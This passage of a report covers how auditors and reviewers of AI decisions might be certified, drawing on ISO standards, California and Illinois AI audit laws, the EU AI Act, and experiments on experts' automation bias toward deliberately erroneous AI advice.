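# Certifying auditors of AI decisions: domain training, agreement between reviewers and conflict-of-interest rules

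## What does it mean to certify someone to audit AI decisions?

Companies and public agencies now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide, or all but decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a course of medical treatment. Auditing such a system means comparing what it or its owner does with stated criteria and reporting a conclusion. People who rely on the report usually cannot repeat the work, so they have to trust the auditor. Certification is meant to give them a basis for that trust. It is a formal finding by an authorised body that a person, process or organisation meets a standard.

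Certifying someone to audit AI decisions is awkward in practice, partly because people who check these decisions do two different jobs under the same name.

### The panel and the 200 denials

A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI system that reads requests for treatment and denies some of them. A panel draws 200 of the denials, reopens the files and marks each denial "justified" or "wrongful".

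The panel's members are reviewers, who re-examine individual AI decisions and score them. An auditor is a person or firm that examines the AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and issues a conclusion. The auditor of this insurer might use the panel's verdicts as evidence, but would also ask questions that can't be answered from any single file, such as whether the insurer handed over a fair sample of its denials and whether anyone with the power to change the system reads the panel's results. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, lists similar audit questions, including whether the system suits the setting in which people use it, whether its data are of adequate quality, and whether someone with real authority, and no direct part in building or running the system, reviews it internally. A physician could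 judge all 200 files well without having a view on any of these questions, and an auditor who can't say whether a particular patient needed a scan could still write a sound report on the insurer's controls.

Writing on AI audits often conflates auditing with reviewing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) started with 4,259 documents and analysed the 58 that dealt with how AI systems interact with other components and their surroundings. Only 44.8% of the 58 used the word "auditor", and most of those gave no indication of the auditor's position, qualifications or skills, which makes it hard to certify people for the job. Nearly two-thirds described joint audits, in which people in several roles share the work. In one, on an AI radiology system, a radiologist and a data scientist have to sit together for hours and read every case where the AI failed,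 so reviewing is part of the audit. The searches date from November 2024 and cover one family of audits, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

### Three ways to fail

Reviewers and auditors can both go wrong because they don't know the field, judge inconsistently or depend on the company they check. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit systems in finance, food safety, pollution control and other industries, and gives evidence on each of these problems.

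Ignorance is the plainest. A reviewer who cannot tell a routine course of a drug from an experimental one has little choice but to accept the reason the insurer wrote in the file. An auditor with the same gap may not notice that the panel's scoring rules leave out half of what matters clinically. Raji and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain monitoring in which better-trained audit teams found significantly more violations than less-trained ones. (More violations found is not quite the same as more violations found correctly, though it points the right way.)

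Inconsistency means that similar cases get different verdicts, so a patient's result depends on who reviews the file. In another study reported in the survey, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on how to apply the health code, so a written code alone was evidently not enough to make them agree. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and more consistent.

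People outside auditing tend to think first of failures caused by an auditor's dependence on the client. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as for its audit, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In a smaller case involving AI, HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consulting company ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments, included no independent evaluation of its data or models, and reached the public through HireVue's own channels. Such terms limit what even an able auditor can find.

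Calling an audit "third-party" does not by itself establish that it is independent. By convention, a company conducts a first-party audit on its own products, a contractual partner conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues point out that a third-party audit may be effectively the same as a first-party one when the audited company picks and pays the auditor and sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little happens after the report.

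The failures can also occur separately, so a certificate that tests for only some of them can miss the others. Three physicians on the insurer's payroll might know the medicine, agree on 195 of the 200 files and favor the insurer in every doubtful one. They would pass tests of knowledge and agreement. A panel with no ties to the insurer would pass a check on finances, but its members might split evenly because they read the rules differently.

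### Terms for judging a reviewer

A *rubric* is a set of written rules for what counts as each grade or verdict. The insurer's rubric might define a denial as wrongful if the patient's record, on the date of the request, met the policy's own conditions for coverage. A *reference set* is a collection of cases with agreed verdicts, such as old denials that senior physicians have already settled, which trainers use to teach and test reviewers. *Calibration* is training reviewers on already scored cases until they apply the rubric the same way, then checking later that they still do. The usual measure of this consistency is kappa, which corrects the agreement between reviewers for the agreement expected by chance.

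Agreement with colleagues is one thing and being right is another, and two further measures deal with being right. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrongful decisions that a reviewer catches. *Specificity* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer leaves standing. Suppose that 40 of the 200 denials really were wrongful and 160 were justified, and that one reviewer marks 30 of the 40 as wrongful but also 16 of the 160. Then

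- sensitivity = 30 / 40 = 75%
- specificity = 144 / 160 = 90%

The reviewer reported 46 wrongful denials when there were 40, and 26 of the individual verdicts are wrong. The reviewer missed ten wrongful denials, leaving those patients without treatment they were owed, and wrongly found against the insurer in sixteen other cases. A certifier who compared only the totals would miss these errors because the totals are close.

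A *conflict of interest* is a financial, employment or other tie that could bias an auditor's or reviewer's judgment, even if it has not yet biased any verdict. *Capture* occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen slowly and without anyone paying for it.

### Certification, accreditation and registration

Everyday English treats these three words as near-synonyms. They differ in who checks whom, and in whether anyone checks at all.

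The international standard for certifying people is ISO/IEC 17024, issued by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current text is the third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026). It sets rules for the certifier, while a certification scheme sets the competence criteria and other requirements for a given occupation. The standard separates *qualification*, which is demonstrated education, training or work experience, from *competence*, which is the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. For example, a medical degree is a qualification, while being able to sort the insurer's files correctly is a competence. An examination may measure competence by written, oral, practical or observational means, so the standard would allow a scheme's owner to give each candidate a reference set of denials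 and score the answers. Certified people must also keep meeting the requirements, so the standard provides for periodic re-assessment.

The ISO/IEC standard defines impartiality as objectivity in the activities of the certification body, its process and its outcome. This bars a certifier from favouring some candidates, but it does not require the certified auditor to be independent of an insurer that later hires her. Whoever writes the scheme has to add any such rule under "other requirements".

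Companies can be certified too, usually for a management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which they run some part of their business. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2015) sets competence, consistency and impartiality requirements for the bodies that certify management systems. The certifier is also the auditor, so it both examines the insurer and issues the certificate. The relevant management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. Patients should be careful about what they infer from an insurer's certificate to this standard, because it covers how the insurer manages AI. An insurer could hold one even if nobody outside the company had reread any of its denials.

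Certifiers can themselves be accredited. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2017), the standard for accreditation bodies, defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that formally demonstrates a body's competence to carry out specific assessment tasks, including certifying persons and management systems. An accreditation body generally derives its authority from government. In the full chain, the accreditation body checks a certifier against ISO/IEC 17024, the certifier examines the auditor, and the auditor examines the insurer. According to ISO, an international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, now brings the national accreditors together. ISO itself does not certify anyone. Its help page *How to become a certification body* explains that ISO writes standards, while independent, largely private bodies issue certificates in their own names. Certifiers do not have to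 seek accreditation, so a certificate can come from an unaccredited body.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that certifications existed for competence in AI assurance, the wider trade of testing AI systems and vouching for them. However, their quality was difficult to establish, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. Accreditation for certifying companies was further along. In about September 2025, UKAS described seven certifiers as close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work, with twelve more applying. An insurer could therefore soon expect to get an accredited certificate for how it manages AI, but a person who might audit that insurer could not get an equivalent certificate for their skill.

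Registration is entry on an official list, but it doesn't always require a test of competence. In the British roadmap's usage, professional registration involves assessing someone's existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, as with dentists or teachers. Under California's new law, an auditor registers by supplying information that covers contact details, services, a standard operating procedure and any certifications held, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors who register there also take on certain duties.

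### From a proposed board to state law

The demand for certified AI auditors first came from people worried about auditors' access to company data. In 2021 Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, argued that journalists, academics and civil society groups had uncovered many of the known harms of AI systems while companies blocked or sued them. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) sets out her remedy: a national system for reporting incidents, an independent oversight board to set audit standards and certify auditors, and access to company data for certified auditors through a regulator. Certification was meant to secure this access as much as to show that an auditor was qualified.

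*Outsider Oversight* followed in 2022 and put the institutional case at length. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of public companies. An AI counterpart could decide whether auditors must rotate, discipline those who break the standards and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. In the audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, wherever the audited party chooses and pays a third-party auditor, some accreditation scheme exists. (They use "accreditation" loosely, for official recognition of the auditor itself.)

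Raji and colleagues were less enthusiastic about compulsory state licences, and their evidence suggests that entry tests may do little to improve quality. Several studies found that changes in licensing requirements for US accountants had no meaningful effect on quality, and stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes. Licensing also tends to reduce the supply of a service, which would be a problem in a field already short of auditors. Inspection after entry worked better in one study, where the accounting board's inspections raised audit quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. They therefore preferred accreditation through a professional organisation, open to law firms, journalists and public interest groups as well as academics. However, the easier the certificate is to get, the less it shows about an auditor, while strict requirements could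 exclude the outsiders whose findings prompted the proposal.

In the US, NTIA concluded in March 2024 that independent AI audits would need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. The UK government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying audit processes and accrediting firms. In September 2025 it chose to start with individuals and suggested auditing as the first specialism. It thought a regulated professional body would be premature, and asked a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework first. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the chartered institute for IT, now leads the consortium's work on professionalisation.

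On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that from 2029 allow only registered auditors to audit compliance with the state's AI rules and create a voluntary higher tier of state-designated verification organisations. One of the sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued that industry cannot be left to assess itself, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires companies to commission an audit, but a third, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Auditors who register must list any certifications they hold, and the value of those certifications will depend on who issued them and what candidates had to demonstrate.

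## What must a reviewer know about the field in which the AI decides?

Anyone who certifies reviewers of AI decisions would presumably require them to know something about the field, such as medicine, lending or teaching. It is less clear how much they need to know and whether that knowledge stops them from accepting an AI system's mistakes.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Examining the hypothetical insurer's 200 denials and the AI system behind them requires knowledge of medicine, AI, auditing and law. A reviewer has to know medicine to say whether a patient with these symptoms needed this scan. An auditor needs to know enough about AI and statistics to ask how the system handles rare conditions and whether 200 files can support a conclusion about 50,000. The auditor also has to know how to draw a sample that the insurer cannot influence, keep evidence, and state the conclusion no more strongly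 than the evidence allows. Legal knowledge is needed to check a denial against the policy the patient bought, because a denial can be medically harsh and still match the policy.

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing AI systems, evaluating models, setting standards or training others. The interviewees agreed that people in AI assurance need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. Their list does not include knowledge of the field in which the AI is used, but Groves and colleagues address this in their recommendations. They point out that checking AI in finance requires different competencies from checking it in social media, and propose that certification consist of modular tracks.

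The UK government studied AI auditors with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. According to the government's summary, every audit role requires specialist knowledge of the sector and knowledge of risks, regulation and ethics. Auditors must be able to evaluate both an AI system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. The research also found that firms rely on in-house training because relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use. Existing occupational standards include the important skills, but they don't mention AI audit or specify which combination an auditor needs.

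"Specialist knowledge of the sector" is too vague to test. It could mean a medical degree, ten years in oncology or a week's reading about health insurance, and British certifiers have not yet agreed on a definition. In June 2026 techUK still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. According to its *One year on*, the consortium responsible for the framework was still working on it a year after the government's roadmap.

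One person rarely has all this knowledge because people acquire it in separate careers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists expected competencies ranging from statistics and software engineering to corporate governance and regulation. An oncologist who sees patients all week has little reason to learn how to draw an audit sample, and a statistician can't learn oncology in a short course.

The usual answer is a mixed team. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a Maltese scheme in which an approved auditor could meet the requirements through a combined set of experts in IT audit, cybersecurity and AI. The list doesn't include experts in the field in which the AI decides, perhaps because the audit was primarily a code review. A team needs more specialists the more directly it examines the product. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024),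 technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products such as medical devices itself, while public bodies that oversee private auditors can employ more generalists. By the same reasoning, a panel that rereads an insurer's denials should consist mostly of clinicians, apart from any patients, while the auditor who examines the insurer's controls can lead a more varied group.

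*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of the leading AI developers, proposes a credential with this division. All auditors would pass a foundational tier in AI systems, audit methodology and ethics, and could then add specialty endorsements.

A team can also lack expertise that the audit requires. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sensibly says that such a team should state how the gap limits its conclusions. Under this rule, a panel without a psychiatrist could still publish its results, but it would have to warn readers that its figures are unreliable for psychiatric denials.

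### What the law requires of reviewers

California and the European Union both have rules about the people who make or supervise decisions based on an AI system's output. The rules don't cover panels that review those decisions afterwards, but they are a natural starting point for a certifier looking for a legal definition of competence.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is the closest to the insurer's case. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California's “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. Under the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, only a licensed physician, or another health care provider competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care. An AI system therefore can't issue a denial by itself.

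The phrase about specific clinical issues leaves open who decides whether a reviewer is competent, and on what evidence. An ophthalmologist is a licensed physician, but she may not be qualified to turn down a heart drug, and the insurer that employs her has an interest in interpreting the phrase generously. The phrase also doesn't specify how she must reach her decision. She might reread the whole file, or she might sign the AI's recommendation ten seconds after seeing it.

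AB 1979 applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices rather than insurers. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox, a vendor's blog. Providers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgment when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The bill also bars AI from independently performing any clinical function that the law reserves for licence holders, and CalMatters reports that licensing boards can seek injunctions against violations.

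The bill was stricter in the spring. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April text, providers would have had to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the system's output and that a professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision. By July, according to the Board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the amended text, providers would have to take reasonable steps to preserve the professional's *ability* to exercise that judgment. A doctor who is free to disagree with the AI but never does would fit the later wording much better than the earlier one. The analyses don't define "reasonable steps" or give a way to show that a judgment was independent.

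The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Among other things, they must be able to understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this division asymmetric. It is also easy to misread. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), for example, places the duty concerning automation bias on deployers, although Article 14 addresses the provider's design of the system.

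"Authority" is a useful addition because a reviewer who spots a mistake but can't overrule it can't help the patient. But the Act doesn't define "necessary" competence for any field, and neither article requires anyone to test whether knowing about automation bias helps overseers catch more errors. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

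### Do experts notice when the AI is wrong?

The Californian rules rely on professional status, as if a qualified person would usually recognize a wrong answer. Researchers have tested this by showing experts AI advice that contains deliberate errors. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, was found long ago in aviation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, finds it in AI-assisted decisions too, including medical diagnosis.

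*Augmentation or erosion?* describes what is probably the best-known experiment on AI advice in medicine, a 2023 study of mammography by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting such scans. For each scan, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestion was correct for the first 10 scans, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The share of scans that readers rated correctly was as follows.

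| Readers | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The table also suggests that an ordinary test would reveal little of the benefit of experience, since novices and the most experienced readers scored within three percentage points of each other when the suggestion was correct. The study's main limitation is that the "AI" was a simulation with an error rate of 30% in the main set, so a hospital can't use the figures to estimate how often its own radiologists go wrong.

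Other medical studies also link less expertise to more deference to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify independently. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging cases, the odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were about a tenth of those among the juniors. That effect is very large, but it comes from only 20 residents, who read text descriptions instead of scans, so I would not base a rule on its size.

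Outside medicine the results are similar. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which is a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 90% in the terms used for the insurer's panel. If 40 of the 200 denials were wrongful and the panel did as well as these experts, it would find about 18 of the 40 and wrongly object to 16 of the other 160. The experts caught 51% of the errors where the AI had reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it had missed something that was. This is a concern for insurance, where a wrongful denial may result from the system overlooking a line in the record. The experts also tended not to revise their own ratings even after noticing a problem. They revised 21% of them where the AI was wrong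 and 17% where it was right.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers recruited online judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly, and both made fewer mistakes on the same questions. So expertise gave the tutors some resistance to bad advice, though most of them would have done better without that advice. The gap between the groups disappeared when the AI supplied only a written explanation.

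Knowing a job well may do little to help a reviewer find errors that show up only across many cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A recruiter who sees one rejected candidate cannot tell whether the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The auditor's statistician has to check for this by comparing many cases.

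Judges are the main exception to automation bias. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on tools that estimate a defendant's risk, and finds that they have at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions, with no sign of over-reliance. A study it cites, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that the tools' influence declined over time. This is evidence against treating automation bias as universal, but it doesn't quite show that judges detect errors, because a judge who ignores the tool altogether will also ignore it when it is right. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, so a certifier would need figures for the specific reviewing job.

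### What training changes

General training in AI does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had all completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

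Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Every participant had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. But it does show that a certificate for such a course is weak evidence that its holder will resist bad advice.

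A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more encouraging results. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose answers again contained errors in three. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The group saw both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light is also a tool rather than something the reviewer knows, so a certified reviewer who moves to an insurer without one presumably loses whatever benefit it gave.

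A popular suggestion is to have reviewers commit to their own verdict before they see the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer to each with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

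In the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. In the rest, they gave it up despite having already committed to it. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources cited supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and nobody randomised what the physicians thought of the sources. Still, an insurer's AI system that quotes a clinical guideline beside each denial could plausibly sway a panel in the same way. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer before seeing the AI's answer, so their study can't show how much answering first helped.

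Hiding the AI's answer altogether can also reduce accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Other participants worked on parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They did not show this uneven pattern, which suggests less over-reliance. However, they scored 25.1 points below the first group where the model was right and did not do significantly better where it was wrong.

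Another approach is to interrupt people with a task that makes them think before they accept an output, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared such interruptions in AI-assisted writing, with errors planted in some of the plans and drafts. The interruption that focused on the plan's assumptions led to the most accurate feedback. The one that used what-if questions did worse than no interruption, and combining the two did worse than assumptions alone, so adding interruptions does not reliably help people catch more errors. Most differences in over-reliance were not statistically significant.

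Teaching reviewers how a particular system tends to fail seems more promising in principle. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in three domains that compared the number of errors detected by people with and without descriptions of an AI's failure patterns. The same design would suit insurance. Researchers could give half of the reviewers a page on the system's typical errors, which might include overlooking earlier treatments that doctors recorded only in free-text notes, and then compare how many wrongful denials each half catches.

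Feedback on seeded errors would go further. Trainers would put known mistakes in a reviewer's practice files, then show the reviewer which ones they missed. Direct evidence that this makes people better at checking AI decisions is hard to find. Seeding is much better established as a way to measure reviewers, and many of the figures above come from it.

### Which specialist should review which denial?

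For the insurer's panel, a reasonable start would be to identify the clinical question in each file and who answers it in ordinary practice. The assignments below are illustrative.

| Denied request | Reviewer | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug outside its approved use | Oncologist who treats that cancer | What evidence supports the use, and which alternatives the patient has already tried |
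| MRI scan for back pain | Physician in spine or rehabilitation medicine | Which symptoms make an early scan necessary |
| Three more weeks of inpatient rehabilitation after a stroke | Rehabilitation physician | How much further recovery is likely, and what care at home can't provide |
| Residential care for a teenager with an eating disorder | Child and adolescent psychiatrist | When outpatient care has failed |
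| Service that the policy excludes | Specialist in coverage law | How to read the policy, since the file raises no clinical question |

This is stricter than requiring the reviewer to be a licensed physician, and the findings on non-specialists give some reason for it. It is also more expensive, and a small panel can't cover everything. A clinician should sort the files, because if the AI system has misread a stroke patient's file as a routine request for physiotherapy, its label would send the file to the wrong reviewer.

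A domain test for these reviewers should use old case files from their specialty with settled verdicts. A multiple-choice exam on oncology would test subject knowledge, which a candidate's medical qualifications probably show already, but not whether she notices that the AI's stated reason for a denial contradicts page 14 of the record. The files should therefore include the AI's reasons, some of which should be fluent, cite a real guideline and still be wrong. Some errors should be omissions, because the experts in *EduPanel* missed many of those.

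It is hard for this panel to judge a file before knowing the AI's answer, because the reviewers know that every file they receive is a denial. The test could get around this by mixing in requests that the insurer approved and removing the outcome from every file. Candidates would give a first verdict on the bare file, then a second after seeing the AI's decision and reasons. A candidate whose first verdicts are poor lacks knowledge of the field. More oncology training won't help a candidate whose first verdicts are good but whose second verdicts move towards the AI's mistakes.

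The certifier should also score the files with AI errors separately. Take the rates from the mammography study and suppose that the AI is wrong in one case out of twenty:

- very experienced readers: 0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5% ≈ 80.5%
- inexperienced readers: 0.95 × 79.7% + 0.05 × 19.8% ≈ 76.7%

The overall scores differ by less than four points, but the scores on the AI's errors alone differ by almost 26. The test must include enough of these errors to give a reliable score. A candidate who catches 6 out of 12 could have a true catch rate from about 21% to 79%, at the 95% confidence level. Catching 25 out of 50 narrows the range to between 36% and 64%. That is still wide, and senior physicians would need a long time to prepare 50 well-made errors in one specialty.

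A few of the exam files should come from outside the candidate's specialty, and the correct answer for those should be "refer this to someone else." An oncologist who confidently rules on a teenager's eating disorder should lose marks, even if her verdict is right.

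## What do current laws, standards and credentials require of AI auditors?

None of the main laws, standards or credentials for AI auditors requires an exam on case files with settled verdicts. Most include a general requirement that auditors be competent and more exact rules about money and employment. Some apply when a company wants a certificate, others when a state compels an audit, an auditor joins a public register, or someone wants a qualification to show employers.

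### The standard for bodies that certify AI management

Since July 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, so certifiers must meet both. BSI, the UK's national standards body, said the aim was to protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. That concern is reasonable, although BSI also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and so gains if customers avoid unchecked rivals.

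The final draft, which ISO (2025) put to a vote that February, has separate clauses on generic technical competence, specific technical competence, how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and outside experts whom the certifier brings in. Together with some rules on records and outsourcing, these clauses take up about five of the document's 31 pages, while conflicts of interest get about one. A binding annex covers audit time, presumably to stop certifiers from undercutting one another with ever shorter audits.

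The clause on conflicts can be short because ISO/IEC 17021-1 already contains the main prohibitions. A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems, and it has to wait two years before certifying a system on which it carried out the client's internal audits. It therefore couldn't write the insurer's AI policy and certify it three months later. However, the insurer still chooses and pays the certifier. The standard lists familiarity with a client as a threat to impartiality but doesn't limit how many years an auditor can work with the same client.

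ISO presents the new standard as a way to have audits done "consistently and credibly", with common procedures meant to provide the consistency. No clause heading in the draft suggests that two audit teams must examine the same insurer separately and compare conclusions, so a certifier could follow every procedure without knowing how often its auditors would disagree.

Accreditation bodies start by checking a certifier's paperwork. NABCB, an Indian accreditation board, uses a form called *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which lists the requirements of both standards. Beside each requirement, the certifier enters the document and clause that address it, and the form records compliance as "yes" or "no". A completed form shows that the certifier has a rule on competence, but not that its auditors are competent.

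### Illinois compels an audit and leaves the auditor loosely defined

ISO certification is voluntary, but Illinois will require the largest AI developers to be audited. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, they must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. Earlier laws in California and New York only require such developers to describe how they use third parties, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

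This law does not cover the hypothetical health insurer, and its audits are not about individual decisions. But a state that requires an AI audit has to say who may do it, and Illinois does so briefly.

Under the Act, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A firm could arguably meet the experience requirement through past hiring alone, without assigning any of those experts to the audit, although its competence to perform that audit would then be open to question. The Act doesn't assign any official to approve auditors, so the developer paying for the audit is the first to judge the auditor's competence.

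Under the independence rule, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor who owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but it is less clear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from the developer does. The Act also sets no cooling-off period or limit on how many years the same auditor can return.

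The rules rely partly on disclosure. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and the procedures for managing those conflicts, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Journalists and rivals can then look up the names, which may deter some auditors with conflicts of interest.

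The auditor must get access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. For security or confidentiality, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit also relies largely on promises the developer chose. The Act lists ten topics for each developer's safety framework and requires the developer to follow its framework, so a company that promised little on each topic could fairly easily receive a favourable report.

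James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, object that the Act provides for no licence, certification, registry or disciplinary board. They run an AI assurance company and stand to gain from a recognised profession, but their description of the text is accurate. They also argue that few existing firms are suited to the work. Large accounting firms can audit an organisation against a control framework but have not yet built frontier AI expertise into their methods, while specialist evaluation labs have the expertise but often have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis say the Act forbids those relationships. That seems too strong, since a lab could study a developer's model without payment or a stake in the company.

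### California's register of AI auditors

California regulates AI auditors but mostly doesn't require companies to hire one. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The narrower first version covered only audits that a state statute required, and no such statute existed at the time, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

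If the insurer hires a firm to check whether its procedures really leave denials to a licensed physician, as SB 1120 requires, that looks like a covered audit, and the firm would have to be on the register from 2029. It is less clear whether the law covers the physicians who reread the 200 denials, because they score decisions and don't assess controls. The firm's duties on competence and independence extend to them if it assigns them to its audit, but the law may not cover them if the insurer recruits them directly for a separate exercise.

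To register, an auditor files its business name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations, up to 500 words describing itself and its services, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to any standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claims about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of its protocols.

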